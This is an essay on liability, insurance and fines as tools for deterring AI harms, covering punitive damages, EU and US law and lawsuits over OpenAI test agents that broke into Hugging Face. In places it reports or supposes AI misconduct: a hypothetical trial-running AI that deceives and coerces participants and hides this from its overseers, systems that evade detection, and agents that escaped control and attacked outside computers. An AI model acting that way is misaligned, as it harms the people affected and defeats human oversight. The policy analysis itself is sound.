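The usual objection to strict liability is that it would discourage innovation. Shavell replies that if a company gives up an activity because it can't afford to pay for the harm, the activity was not worth doing. This is right if the company receives all the benefits, but if some go to other people, the activity may be worth doing even when the company can't afford to pay for the harm.

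Suppose the model with $1.5 billion of expected harm would earn its developer $1 billion and bring $800 million of benefits to people who don't pay for it. Society would gain $300 million from the release, but a strictly liable developer would refuse. A negligence rule would allow the release, but it would also allow it if the outside benefits were only $100 million and the release left society worse off. Shavell and Weil both favour keeping strict liability and subsidising the outside benefits. With a subsidy equal to those benefits, the developer would release the model if they were $800 million but not if they were $100 million.

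This solution is hardest to apply to open models. Kahn lists damage to open development as a drawback of strict liability. Suppose an open model would earn its developer $50 million, cause $100 million of expected harm and give its users $300 million of benefits. Society would gain $250 million, but a strictly liable developer would not release the model without a subsidy, and a government would struggle to measure the benefits of a model that people download for free. An exemption for open models would avoid this problem, but it would let a developer escape liability for a dangerous model by giving it away.

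## What can liability do about harm too large to pay for?

So far, we have assumed that the hypothetical developer can pay for a $50 billion disaster. Suppose instead that it can pay at most $10 billion. A disaster would bankrupt it, and the victims would never collect the other $40 billion. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages it owes, and the damages beyond what it can pay don't deter it.

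Under strict liability, the developer now expects to pay 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, if it skips the safety measure. With the measure, it expects to pay $20 million. The measure saves it $80 million and costs $200 million, so it skips the measure. Negligence does little better. A careful developer would owe nothing, but that still saves it only $100 million. Under strict liability, the developer would need more than $25 billion to lose before the measure was worth buying:

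$$0.008 \times \$25\text{ billion} = \$200\text{ million}.$$

The developer also has no financial reason to make a disaster smaller unless it can bring the harm below $10 billion. A precaution that cut the harm from $50 billion to $15 billion would spare other people $350 million on average but save the developer nothing. The developer would release the earlier model with a 3% risk, because it would expect to pay $300 million in damages, which is a fifth of the expected harm and far less than the model earns.

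A company's owners can lose more than its victims collect, because bankruptcy also destroys the profits they hoped to make later. Owners with as much at stake as the OpenAI Foundation might well want the measure. But the harm from some disasters would exceed the value of any company. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million (Filan, 2024, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*), so a million deaths would come to $10 trillion. After a worse catastrophe, there might be no working courts to award damages.

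### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of catastrophe when they cause a smaller accident that they can pay for. Courts would do this by adding punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish or deter.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them and hides this from the humans in charge. The drug then harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000, for a total of $10 million in compensation. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm from that risk was

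$$0.002 \times \$1\text{ trillion} = \$2\text{ billion},$$

so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

Some accidents reveal more about the risk of catastrophe than others. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula that allows for this. A plaintiff's punitive damages are

$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}.$$

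$N$ is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for, $C_P$ is the plaintiff's own loss, and $C_T$ is the total expected harm that the developer could pay for. $E_P$ measures how much precautions that protect this plaintiff would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if halving the plaintiff's expected harm also halves that risk, and 0.2 if halving the harm cuts the risk by only 10%. $E_A$ is the average of this measure across all the harm that the developer could pay for.

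Suppose the AI's deception harmed 50 of the participants and an ordinary dosing error harmed the other 50. If $E_P$ is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the error, the average is 0.6. The deceived participants would receive about $33 million each and the others about $7 million, which still adds up to $2 billion.

The trial example leaves out how likely the accident was. An award of $2 billion matches the risk only if the accident was certain. If the chance was one in ten, the developer's expected payment was $200 million for creating $2 billion of expected harm, and the court would have to award $20 billion to correct this. The formula produces the larger award if $C_T$ is the harm the developer should have expected before deployment, which is how Weil defines it. But Weil also suggests estimating $C_T$ from the harm the system actually did, which would leave the award at $2 billion.

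With the right award, the method would work on the invented developer. Suppose that near misses are ten times as common as disasters, so the developer has a 10% chance of one without the measure and a 2% chance with it. The court charges $4 billion in punitive damages for each near miss. Leaving out the small amounts of compensation, the developer expects to pay:

| | Without the measure | With the measure | Saving |
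|---|---|---|---|
| Damages after a disaster | $100 million | $20 million | $80 million |
| Punitive damages after a near miss | $400 million | $80 million | $320 million |
| Total | $500 million | $100 million | $400 million |

The totals equal the full expected harm, although the developer never has to pay more than it has. It therefore buys the measure.

### Would a court award them?

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. A developer that tested its model and sincerely thought it safe would probably have shown neither. Courts also resist punitive awards that are many times the compensation, because of the constitutional right to due process. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples, but the award in the trial example is 200 times the compensation.

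Weil thinks state courts have the power to drop the recklessness requirement, but told Filan that nobody should expect them to. Polinsky and Shavell had long argued that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes liability, and courts did not adopt the idea. One reason may be that many people see punitive damages as an expression of society's disapproval, which a company that did its best doesn't seem to deserve. Weil puts more hope in state legislatures, which could abolish the requirement by statute. A statute would also warn companies in advance, which would weaken the constitutional objection.

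A jury would then have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil suggests that experts test the model and estimate two probabilities for each route to catastrophe: that the model is capable of taking it, and that it would do so if it could. If these were 2% and 10%, the risk from that route would be 0.2%. Adding up the risks from each route gives a minimum, because the experts may have missed some routes. The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before deployment, without assuming that the developer should have known the accident would happen.

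Experts would disagree widely about the danger from AI, since some people put it at one in a million and others above 10%. Weil replies that juries can be quite inaccurate as long as they are right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. This is true only if the developer can pay the highest awards. Suppose the right award for a near miss is $4 billion and the developer can pay at most $10 billion. If one jury in four awards $16 billion and the rest award nothing, the average award is correct, but the developer expects to pay only $2.5 billion.

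The economist Robin Hanson proposed a version that would leave juries less discretion. The award would depend on how many items an accident matched on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil considers Hanson's formula arbitrary, but would accept a fixed formula if someone found a good one with inputs juries could estimate.

Punitive damages would also give participants who lost $100,000 a huge windfall. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, discusses sending part of those damages to an AI safety fund, which would reduce the temptation to exaggerate an injury or seek one out.

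### If small accidents don't come first

Punitive damages of this kind depend on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. If the hypothetical developer were no more likely to have a near miss than a catastrophe, a court could collect at most $10 billion for either. The measure would then save the developer only $160 million, so the developer would again skip it.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil concedes this limit. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum a developer can insure. If that sum is $10 billion, the maximum would be $10 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the maximum would be $100 billion, far below the $1 trillion in the trial example.

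Filan worries that the most dangerous systems may also be the best at avoiding detection, so that a system either behaves well or does something terrible and gets away with it. Weil replies that such a system might still attempt harm too early and fail, or might care only about some narrow task and not mind getting caught. Liability can also influence developers who expect such accidents, even if none happen. But Weil does not claim to know how common near misses will be, and would consider requiring government approval if they looked unlikely.

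Developers might also learn to prevent only the small accidents. Weil's formula is partly a response to this. If the developer in the trial example had protected half of the participants, the other 50 would have received $40 million each, for the same total of $2 billion. The developer would gain much more by reducing the risk of catastrophe. But if it prevented every small accident, nobody could sue and it would pay nothing, however large the remaining risk. Weil told Filan that this is a real worry.

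The July break-in resembles the near misses Weil has in mind, but Hugging Face chose not to sue. Courts can't award punitive damages for even a clear near miss unless someone brings a case.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would combine punitive damages with a requirement that developers buy insurance before deploying a model or hold enough capital instead. A regulator would set the amount of cover based on the worst harm it estimates the model could do, and insurers would set the premium.

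Suppose the invented developer needs $50 billion of cover, and an insurer charges the expected harm plus 30% for its own costs and profit:

| | Premium | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Release without the measure | $650 million | $350 million |
| Release with the measure | $130 million | $670 million |

The developer buys the measure because it saves $520 million in premiums. The premium for the model with a 3% risk would be $1.95 billion, so the developer would not release that model. Insurance also helps when a developer is too optimistic, because the premium depends on the insurer's view of the risk.

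All of this assumes the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the measure. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the developer gains nothing by spending the $200 million. Insurance could then weaken the developer's incentive to take care, a problem economists call moral hazard, because the insurer would pay for accidents the developer used to pay for.

Insurers can limit moral hazard through inspections, safety conditions, premiums set for each company, and deductibles, which leave part of each loss with the customer (Trout, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025). But an insurer would find it hard to judge how a new model might behave, especially without access to it. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to approved users in 2026, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers could only "price uncertainty rather than risk",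 according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) by CSIS, an American policy institute.

Insurers have a mixed record of making their customers safer. American fire insurers founded the body that writes fire codes, and car insurers paid for crash tests that influenced car design. An insurer benefits directly when risk falls after it has sold a policy, as the legal research group LawAI points out. But cyber insurers mostly competed on price and breadth of cover and checked little, according to research by Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) that CSIS describes. They also reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance more attacks.

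Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thinks insurance can reduce harm most when it covers catastrophes that affect people who aren't a company's customers, because they can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, that would cover only catastrophic risks for a few leading developers. A single insurer wouldn't have to relax its checks to win customers from competitors, though it would have less reason to keep its prices down.

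Trout would not let developers meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurance company that insures only its owner. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives. Unless a captive buys cover from outside insurers, it only moves the developer's own money into a separate company, so it does not make a judgment-proof developer able to pay for the harm it causes.

The amount of coverage matters as much as the checks. Weil told Filan that the largest insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. If the hypothetical developer bought one and kept its own $10 billion at risk beyond that coverage, the measure would save it $104 million in premiums and $80 million in expected damages. The total, $184 million, is still slightly less than the measure costs. Weil would start with a low estimate of how much coverage developers can buy and raise it whenever one bought more.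 He would use punitive damages for larger harms.

### What insurers will cover

AI developers currently can't buy anything close to $10 billion of insurance. In October 2025 Semafor reported that OpenAI had as much as $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though sources disagreed about the figure. Anthropic had to pay part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. A year later, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

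| Cover | Amount |
|---|---|
| Armilla, an AI insurance specialist | Up to $25 million per customer |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer | Up to $50 million per customer |
| OpenAI's reported cover | Up to $300 million |
| Largest policies of any kind, by Weil's estimate | About $10 billion |
| Possible harm from the invented developer's model | $50 billion |

Most ordinary business policies date from before the AI boom and don't mention AI, so they may cover AI-related losses by default. Insurers are preparing to exclude these losses. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes coverage for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from general business policies, and the other two remove only some of that coverage. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, went further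 with an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI in some policies, including those that protect company directors.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. But insurers may not use the exclusions they get approved. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no plans to use it. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will prefer to charge more and keep the business. Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell insurers evidence about AI risks, told the trade journalist Hinton in November that insurers were removing AI coverage from policies faster than they were adding it (*AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, 2026).

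New insurance products are also appearing. The insurer CFC added AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026. Munich Re has insured the accuracy of AI systems since 2018 and pays out if a system performs worse than an agreed standard. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor all of a customer's AI agents and block dangerous actions, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). If this works, Harbor would have much better information than an insurer that relies on a questionnaire.

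Insurers are cautious partly because they have little experience of AI losses. CSIS lists cases with payouts ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for bad advice from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Insurers also rely on their customers not all having accidents at once, but a fault in one popular model could harm thousands of companies on the same day.

CSIS worries that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, because many businesses won't do what they can't insure. Losing cover also gives a company with plenty of money more reason to be careful, since it now pays for its own accidents, but if the company has little money, the main effect is that its victims go unpaid. Most of the exclusions affect businesses that use AI, so they are weaker evidence about the incentives of frontier developers than the small size of OpenAI's policy.

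### Sharing the cost with rivals

If insurers can't provide enough money, other developers might. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes shared residual liability, under which AI companies would pay part of the cost of a catastrophe at another company. Suppose four rivals with $10 billion each had to pay whatever the hypothetical developer could not. Victims could then collect the full $50 billion. The measure would still save the developer only $80 million, but it would save the rivals $320 million between them. The rivals would then have good reason to pay for the measure themselves, or to share safety research that makes it cheaper. As with other public goods, though, each rival would prefer the others to pay.

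The US nuclear industry already shares the cost of large accidents. Private insurers would not cover nuclear power plants at a price utilities could afford, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has since extended it to 2065. Each operator must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a common fund, up to a limit. The Act also caps their liability, so the public in effect bears the risk of anything larger.

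Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested the Act as a model for AI in 2024, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance as nuclear operators do. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal fund for AI catastrophes but says the fund could not simply copy the nuclear scheme, because the United States has about a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses. This objection is weaker against a scheme that covers only the few companies that train frontier models.

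Weil objects to the liability cap because it leaves developers with less reason to prevent the largest disasters, though it may be reasonable if the aim is to compensate victims. Regulators also know how to make nuclear plants safe, so they can use safety rules to make up for the weaker incentive. Weil thinks nobody could yet write such rules for advanced AI.

Suppose that, under this scheme, each of four developers buys $2 billion of insurance and promises up to $3 billion more after an accident at any of them. Victims could then collect $14 billion, compared with $10 billion from the invented developer alone. But the measure would save that developer only $40 million ($24 million in expected contributions and $16 million in premiums, leaving out the insurer's markup), half of the $80 million it would save under ordinary liability.

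The result depends on how much insurance the law requires. If the developer had to buy $30 billion of cover, at a premium that reflected its own precautions, the measure would save it $240 million in premiums, so it would buy the measure. This would be true even if the law capped its liability at $30 billion, because a cap weakens deterrence only if the developer or its insurer could have paid more. But even with this much cover, the developer would still release the model with the 3% risk, because it would pay a premium of $900 million to earn $1 billion.

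## Where does the law on liability for AI harm stand?

Insurance requirements and punitive damages deter a developer only if victims have a realistic chance of winning in court. Some victims in the European Union will soon have a better chance, because software makers will become liable for defects just as makers of physical goods are. In the United States, judges are applying older state laws to chatbots and runaway AI agents while Congress considers several proposals.

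### Europe's revised Product Liability Directive

For almost forty years, it was unclear whether European product liability law applied to software. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), settles this by listing software as a product. This includes AI systems and cloud services, as the Austrian app developer Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*. A company is liable if it develops a system or sells it under its own name. Free and open-source software is exempt only when its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, so a company that gives away an open model as part of its business would probably still be liable.

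Victims have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect, or than the law requires. Courts have to consider, among other things, the product's cybersecurity and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. It is hard to know how a court will apply this test to a general AI model. Most people would expect a chatbot not to attack a hospital, even if they don't expect it to be right about everything.

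A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably appeared after the sale. That defence fails if the defect comes from software the manufacturer still controls, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. A frontier developer that runs a model on its own servers would therefore stay responsible for keeping the model safe.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a case. If a victim presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant records, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a victim proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect. If technical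 complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Making cases easier to prove could change the hypothetical developer's decision. Suppose the developer could pay for a disaster in full, the directive covered 60% of the harm, and courts would find the model defective with or without the safety measure. If victims could prove their case for 70% of the covered harm, the developer would expect to bear 42% of the total. The measure would then save it $168 million, less than the $200 million it costs. If the presumptions raised the share victims could prove to 90%, the developer would expect to bear 54% and save $216 million, so it would buy the measure.

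Under one defence that matters a lot for frontier AI, a company owes nothing if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so the company's own ignorance is not enough. Still, AI models often behave in ways their developers did not expect, and a developer that can rely on this defence has less reason to look for new ways of finding defects. Countries may drop the defence in some circumstances. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetic engineering products, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

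The old rules allowed countries to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect, and Germany set its cap at €85 million. The new directive forbids such caps but doesn't require companies to carry insurance, so a developer can still be judgment-proof, meaning it lacks the money to pay for a disaster. Countries may set up funds for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without using public money. Such funds could allow developers to share costs in the way described earlier.

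### The December start date

The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The old rules continue to apply to products already on the market by then. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December to 8 December.

National parliaments have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December, and many are behind. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished and twelve other countries had drafts. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

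Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed a law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Austria was still consulting on a draft in November, and Januschewsky found no government bill in parliament as of 4 December. Victims generally can't sue a private company directly under a directive, so in a country that misses the deadline they may have to rely on the old law for a while.

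### What the directive leaves out

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Property used exclusively for work doesn't count, and neither does data used for work. Someone who loses money without any of these kinds of damage can't claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses from an AI agent. The directive stops companies from using contracts to exclude liability for injuries, but it doesn't affect contract terms about lost money.

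Hugging Face could not have used the directive after the July break-in, even if the new rules had already applied, because only individuals, not companies, can claim under it. OpenAI could also have argued that it had never placed the test models on the market. The rules might still cover an internal test in Europe, because "putting into service" includes a company's first use of its own product there for commercial purposes.

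The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have covered fault-based claims by both individuals and companies. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

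The break-ins revived the argument. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer responsible. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and accused the other side of "screaming for more regulation".

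The phone charger comparison is a weak argument for a new law because the revised Product Liability Directive already treats chargers and AI software alike. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger because it concerns a real gap in the law. Kokalari's answer doesn't fill that gap, since the AI Act provides for penalties against a developer but not for compensation to a company that the developer's agents have hacked. The Act could still help some individual victims, because a defect would be easier to prove if the developer had broken a safety rule.

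The disagreement doesn't follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss belongs to the same political group as Kokalari, but Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that Voss was among the members of parliament who see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, insists that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. The old proposal would not have made developers strictly liable, so bringing it back unchanged would help victims less than some of its supporters suggest.

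### Is a chatbot a product in the United States?

The best-known American ruling on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to continue. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations.

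This resembles a 2023 ruling on social media, in which a federal judge in California looked at each feature of the apps separately instead of asking whether an app as a whole was a product. An AI system's design may be hard to separate from its output. Age checks are clearly part of the design, but a model's tendency to encourage a distressed user comes from its training and appears only in what it writes.

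At that stage, Conway also declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. She let Garcia pursue Google on the theory that it had supplied a component of the app. A frontier developer whose model runs inside another company's product could face the same claim.

The ruling allowed the case to go ahead but didn't decide whether the app was defective. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling, and other judges don't have to follow it. Kahn noted that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, which may make it harder for other victims to collect damages.

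In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. Walters had to show that OpenAI was at fault, and the judge gave weight to the company's efforts to reduce errors and its warnings that ChatGPT makes them. In a product liability case without a fault requirement, those efforts would have mattered less.

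None of this helps much with the July break-in, because OpenAI had not sold the models and Hugging Face was not using them. A victim of an internal test would have to rely on negligence or try to persuade a court that the testing was abnormally dangerous.

### Lawsuits over the break-ins

State governments have relied mostly on other kinds of law. On 1 June, before the break-in, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). The state accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks. It wants the court to stop these practices and to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. Personal liability could deter managers even when the company cannot pay the damages it owes.

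After the break-in, fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to it until the company showed it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in a state court in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring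 the public that it tested models under strict control.

In the suit, Bonta claims that OpenAI's promises about safety violate California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights shared by many people. Neither claim requires the state to show that a model is a product.

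Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeal court used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from older homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it to a maker of opioid painkillers. An AI developer whose own tests attack other people's computers may be easier to hold liable than a company whose customers misuse its product.

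Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and end the nuisance. He also wants the company to return any money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations and pay civil penalties. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the penalties at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If the court counted 80 violations, the two defendants would pay only $400,000 in civil penalties between them.

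But a court can count violations in other ways. In a case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted each marketing message as a violation and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million. If judges counted OpenAI's safety statements the same way, its penalty could be much larger, and would depend on how often OpenAI had described its safeguards, not on how much damage its agents did. A company could avoid such penalties by making its safeguards match its promises, or by promising less.

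Even a large penalty would go to the state, not to Hugging Face. But the state can sue even though Hugging Face chose not to, and a court could order specific precautions without anyone calculating the harm.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be true, but a risk would not be reasonable just because every company took it. The court has yet to test Bonta's allegations.

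### Proposals in Washington

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the question in *Garcia* by classifying AI systems as products under federal law. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. They would also be liable for supplying a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, which is close to strict liability. A company that deploys someone else's system would take on the developer's liability if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Victims, state attorneys general and the federal government could all sue, and developers could not use contracts to escape liability.

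On 30 September 2026 a group of senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Criminal penalties could also work where damages don't, since a manager can go to prison even if the company has no money left. But prosecutors usually have to prove a guilty state of mind beyond reasonable doubt, which would be difficult in a case like the July break-in, where nobody had told the models to attack.

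Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a week later, on 7 October, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages. Such a bill would change the hypothetical developer's decision only if it made the developer bear more than half of the harm.

Altman has suggested a liability framework since the break-in. According to Stanciuc, who compares it to van Sparrentak's plan, it would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks autonomously. Basing liability on a model's capabilities is sensible because a dangerous model can cause harm before it goes on sale. But developers might then avoid testing what their models can do, so the rule would need independent testing or a penalty for failing to test.

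OpenAI might also gain from such a law. Altman has warned of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open-source models, and liability would probably be hardest on the companies that release those models, since they can't recall or monitor them. This doesn't make the proposal bad. A rule that applied to every developer would also reduce the commercial disadvantage of being careful, but it wouldn't remove the pressure to release first.

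How much difference the proposals would make depends on whether they use negligence or strict liability. Kahn warns that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses, a drawback that has little to do with safety. A developer that has to pay for accidents at a customer's company may prefer to offer the customer's service itself, because it would then have more control.

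### How developers have responded

AI companies now tell investors and the public that liability is a serious risk. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed its insurance, and that it describes liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. But companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose serious risks, and even a vague warning can protect them from shareholder lawsuits. The warnings are good evidence that Anthropic's lawyers are worried about liability, but not that this worry has changed how its engineers work.

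OpenAI changed its safety practices after the break-in. By late August it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. These changes began before the September lawsuit and well before California's, so neither suit could have prompted them. OpenAI may have been trying to avoid lawsuits, but it also had a reputation to protect and a share listing to prepare.

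Government pressure makes the effect of liability even harder to isolate. In October the White House ordered frontier developers to disclose any known incidents with rogue agents and help the affected organisations repair the damage. Kahn calls this the closest the Trump administration had come to imposing a requirement on AI companies. Like liability, the order makes developers help repair damage their agents cause, but no victim has to win in court first.

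Liability can also give companies a reason to disclose less. According to California's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. Bonta also accuses the company of refusing to provide details. If OpenAI withheld information because it feared lawsuits, liability may have made it harder for other developers to learn from its mistakes.

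The clearest signs that lawsuits change behaviour come from consumer chatbots. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters, five months after the *Garcia* ruling. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, sued it over his death. But regulators and journalists were also putting pressure on both companies at the time. Child safety features are also very different from the precautions that might have contained OpenAI's agents.

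A better test would compare developers' precautions before and after a change in the law, as González and colleagues did with workplace accidents in Argentina. Europe's uneven adoption of the new directive may not provide such a test, because a developer usually sells the same model in Lithuania and Spain, so any extra care would probably benefit people in both.

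## How large must fines be to change behaviour?

A regulator can fine a developer for leaving its monitoring off even if nothing goes wrong, so a fine doesn't depend on a victim winning in court. Whether the developer switches the monitoring on depends on the size of the fine and the chance of having to pay it.

### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking a rule as a gamble. A company that cares only about money will obey if

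$$p \times F > G,$$

where $p$ is the chance of being caught and fined, $F$ is the fine and $G$ is the gain from breaking the rule. The invented developer saves $200 million by skipping the safety measure. If the law requires the measure and the chance of a fine is 25%, the fine has to be more than

$$\frac{\$200\text{ million}}{0.25} = \$800\text{ million}.$$

The 25% chance of a fine has to account for everything that can go wrong for the regulator. A regulator that notices half of all violations and wins half of those cases penalises only 25% of violations. If the fine came four years later, it would have to be about $1.17 billion to deter a developer that can earn 10% a year on its money. And if taking the measure would also make the developer lose $300 million in sales to a rival, as in the race example, the gain from skipping it is $500 million and the fine has to exceed $2 billion.

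Inspections are expensive and fines are not, so a regulator can save money by inspecting less often and fining more heavily, but only until the fine reaches the most a developer can pay. If the invented developer had a 1% chance of being caught, it would take a fine of more than $20 billion to deter it. It can pay at most $10 billion, so no fine will deter it if the chance of being caught is below 2%.

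A regulator could also base the fine on harm rather than the developer's gain. Skipping the measure adds $400 million of expected harm, so with a 25% chance of detection the fine would be $1.6 billion. The choice matters when a rule requires a measure that costs more than the harm it prevents. If the measure cost $500 million, a developer facing a $1.6 billion fine would skip it, which is the right result for society. A fine based on the developer's gain would be above $2 billion and would force it to buy the measure anyway.

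### The maximum fines

The EU's AI Act sets separate fines for AI systems, such as chatbots or recruitment tools, and for the general-purpose models underneath them. Article 99 sets the amounts for systems, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces it with the EU's July 2026 changes. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the rules for models, which matter most to frontier developers. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large frontier developers.

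| Rule | What it punishes | Maximum fine | Who enforces it | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practices | For example, systems that manipulate people harmfully | 7% of worldwide revenue or €35 million | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | August 2026; newest bans from December 2026 |
| AI Act, other duties for systems | For example, not labelling deepfakes | 3% or €15 million | National authorities or the AI Office | August 2026; high-risk systems from December 2027 |
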